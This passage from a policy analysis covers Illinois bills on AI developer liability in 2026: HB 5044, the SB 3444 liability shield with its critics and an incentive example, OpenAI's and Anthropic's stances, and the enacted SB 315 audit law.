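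Illinois considered both expanding and limiting liability for AI harms. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supported HB 5044, a bill that would define chatbots as products and allow strict liability for the harm they cause. SB 3444 would instead have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage above $1bn. The protection would have applied even if a model had helped someone make a nuclear or biological weapon, but not if the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

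To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also have qualified by accepting the EU's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plans. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". The law professor Anat Lior objected that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard.

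The shield would have mattered most for harms that developers can pay for. In the hypothetical example, a $10bn company expects to lose only $1m from a possible $1 trillion catastrophe, so the shield would have removed only a $1m incentive to prevent it. If the same company faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5bn of damage, ordinary liability would give it the full $5m incentive to prevent the harm, and the shield would have removed that entire incentive.

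OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*), and Anthropic opposed it. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability shield. It said it had backed the bill because it wanted consistent safety rules and had been silent on the shield. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". That makes it hard to accept the company's silence as neutrality.

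SB 3444 appears to have stalled in committee. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead, and the Illinois House passed it unanimously in late May. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The law requires large developers to have yearly independent audits. Those audits could give insurers and juries some of the evidence Weil's proposal needs, but they do not increase the amount a developer can pay.
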